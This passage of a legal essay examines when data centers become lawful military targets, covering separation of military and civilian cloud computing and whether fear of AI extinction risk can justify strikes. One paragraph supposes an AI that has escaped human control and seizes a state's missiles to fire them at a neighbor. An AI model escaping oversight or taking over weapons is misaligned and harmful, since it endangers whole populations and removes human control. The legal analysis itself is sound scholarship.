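The protocol also gives special protection to the nuclear power plant nearby. It generally forbids attacking military objectives close to such plants if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

### Keeping military work separate

Defenders must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attacks, which may mean keeping military computing out of civilian buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Microsoft reserves some cloud regions for the Pentagon. An army that can't completely separate its computing from civilian computing could at least avoid buildings that handle health records. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that governments may determine much of the risk in peacetime, when they decide where to build data centers and how to protect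 them.

Hickey and colleagues, who advise technology companies, note that cloud providers often use software to separate military from civilian data while keeping both on the same machines. Physical separation may not be possible when an army buys a standard commercial service.

SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all. This is better understood as a proposal than as a description of current law, because the group also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep the sites from becoming lawful targets. A complete ban would protect the public, but it would also give armies a reason to move their most important computers into the protected buildings. SMEX's demand for a firewall between military and civilian uses addresses this problem.

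### Does danger to humanity make a site a target?

Lawyers have mostly asked about data centers that help an army fight, but a rogue data center of the kind Yudkowsky describes may not do that. Suppose a company outside the treaty is training a general-purpose model for paying customers, and a coalition believes the model will kill everyone. The site fails the first part of the test because it contributes nothing to military action. The coalition can't rely on the site's purpose either, since nobody intends to use the model in a war and the coalition itself believes the catastrophe would be an accident.

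The coalition could argue that preventing extinction meets the second part of the test because it would save the coalition's soldiers along with everyone else. Schmitt rejects a similar claim, that forcing an enemy to negotiate is a military advantage, because accepting it would leave the word "military" with no meaning. Even if the coalition's argument succeeded, the site would still have to meet the first part.

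Proportionality is an equally poor fit for the coalition's motive, because it compares harm to civilians with military advantage. The eight billion lives that the coalition hopes to save would not count in favor of the strike. The rule restrains governments that are sure of a danger and wrong, though someone who was sure about this danger would find it absurd. For example, a country at war might sincerely believe that its enemy's virus laboratories could start a pandemic that would kill millions. If that belief were enough to justify an attack, the country could bomb civilian scientists whenever its own experts were frightened.

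The law of war gives dams, dykes and nuclear power stations extra protection because bombing them could release the water or radioactive material they contain. A data center may instead be dangerous if it is left alone, and no existing rule covers an object of that kind.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, attackers must limit civilian harm "subject to mission requirements". Under the law of armed conflict, the needs of an operation also affect which precautions count as feasible. But that law requires the attacker to call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive, however important the mission is.

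An AI that had escaped human control would be a harder case. If it were attacking its host country as well as others, it would not be contributing to any enemy's military action. The host might agree to a foreign airstrike, in which case the two states would not be at war, and the host's own law and human rights law would largely govern the operation. If the AI had seized the host's missiles and was firing them at a neighbor, the neighbor could argue much more convincingly that the computers running the attack were a military objective, but lawyers would still have to decide who the enemy was.

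### Projects with military aims

A state project can meet the test even if the argument doesn't rely on extinction risk. If a defense ministry pays for a training run and plans to use the model to find enemy submarines, its contracts and orders would be good evidence of the data center's purpose. An enemy already at war with that state would therefore not have to wait until the model was in service before attacking.

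The advantage of destroying the site would also have to be definite. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual says the advantage need not be immediate but can't be hypothetical or speculative. Destroying a model that will make an existing system better at finding submarines offers a fairly clear advantage. The advantage of stopping a superintelligence because it is predicted to invent decisive new weapons is much more speculative. An attacker might therefore find it easier to justify bombing a data center over a modest military model than over the project that supporters of MAIM fear most.

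In a war between the United States and China, an attacker might not need to cite superintelligence to justify striking a data center. Leading AI companies sell to armed forces as well as the public, so some of their data centers would probably qualify as military targets because of ordinary military work. The attacker would still have to establish which ones qualified and weigh the harm to everyone else who relied on them.

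If training ended and the army ran the finished model elsewhere, the attacker would have to find the buildings running the copies and would need separate evidence for each one.
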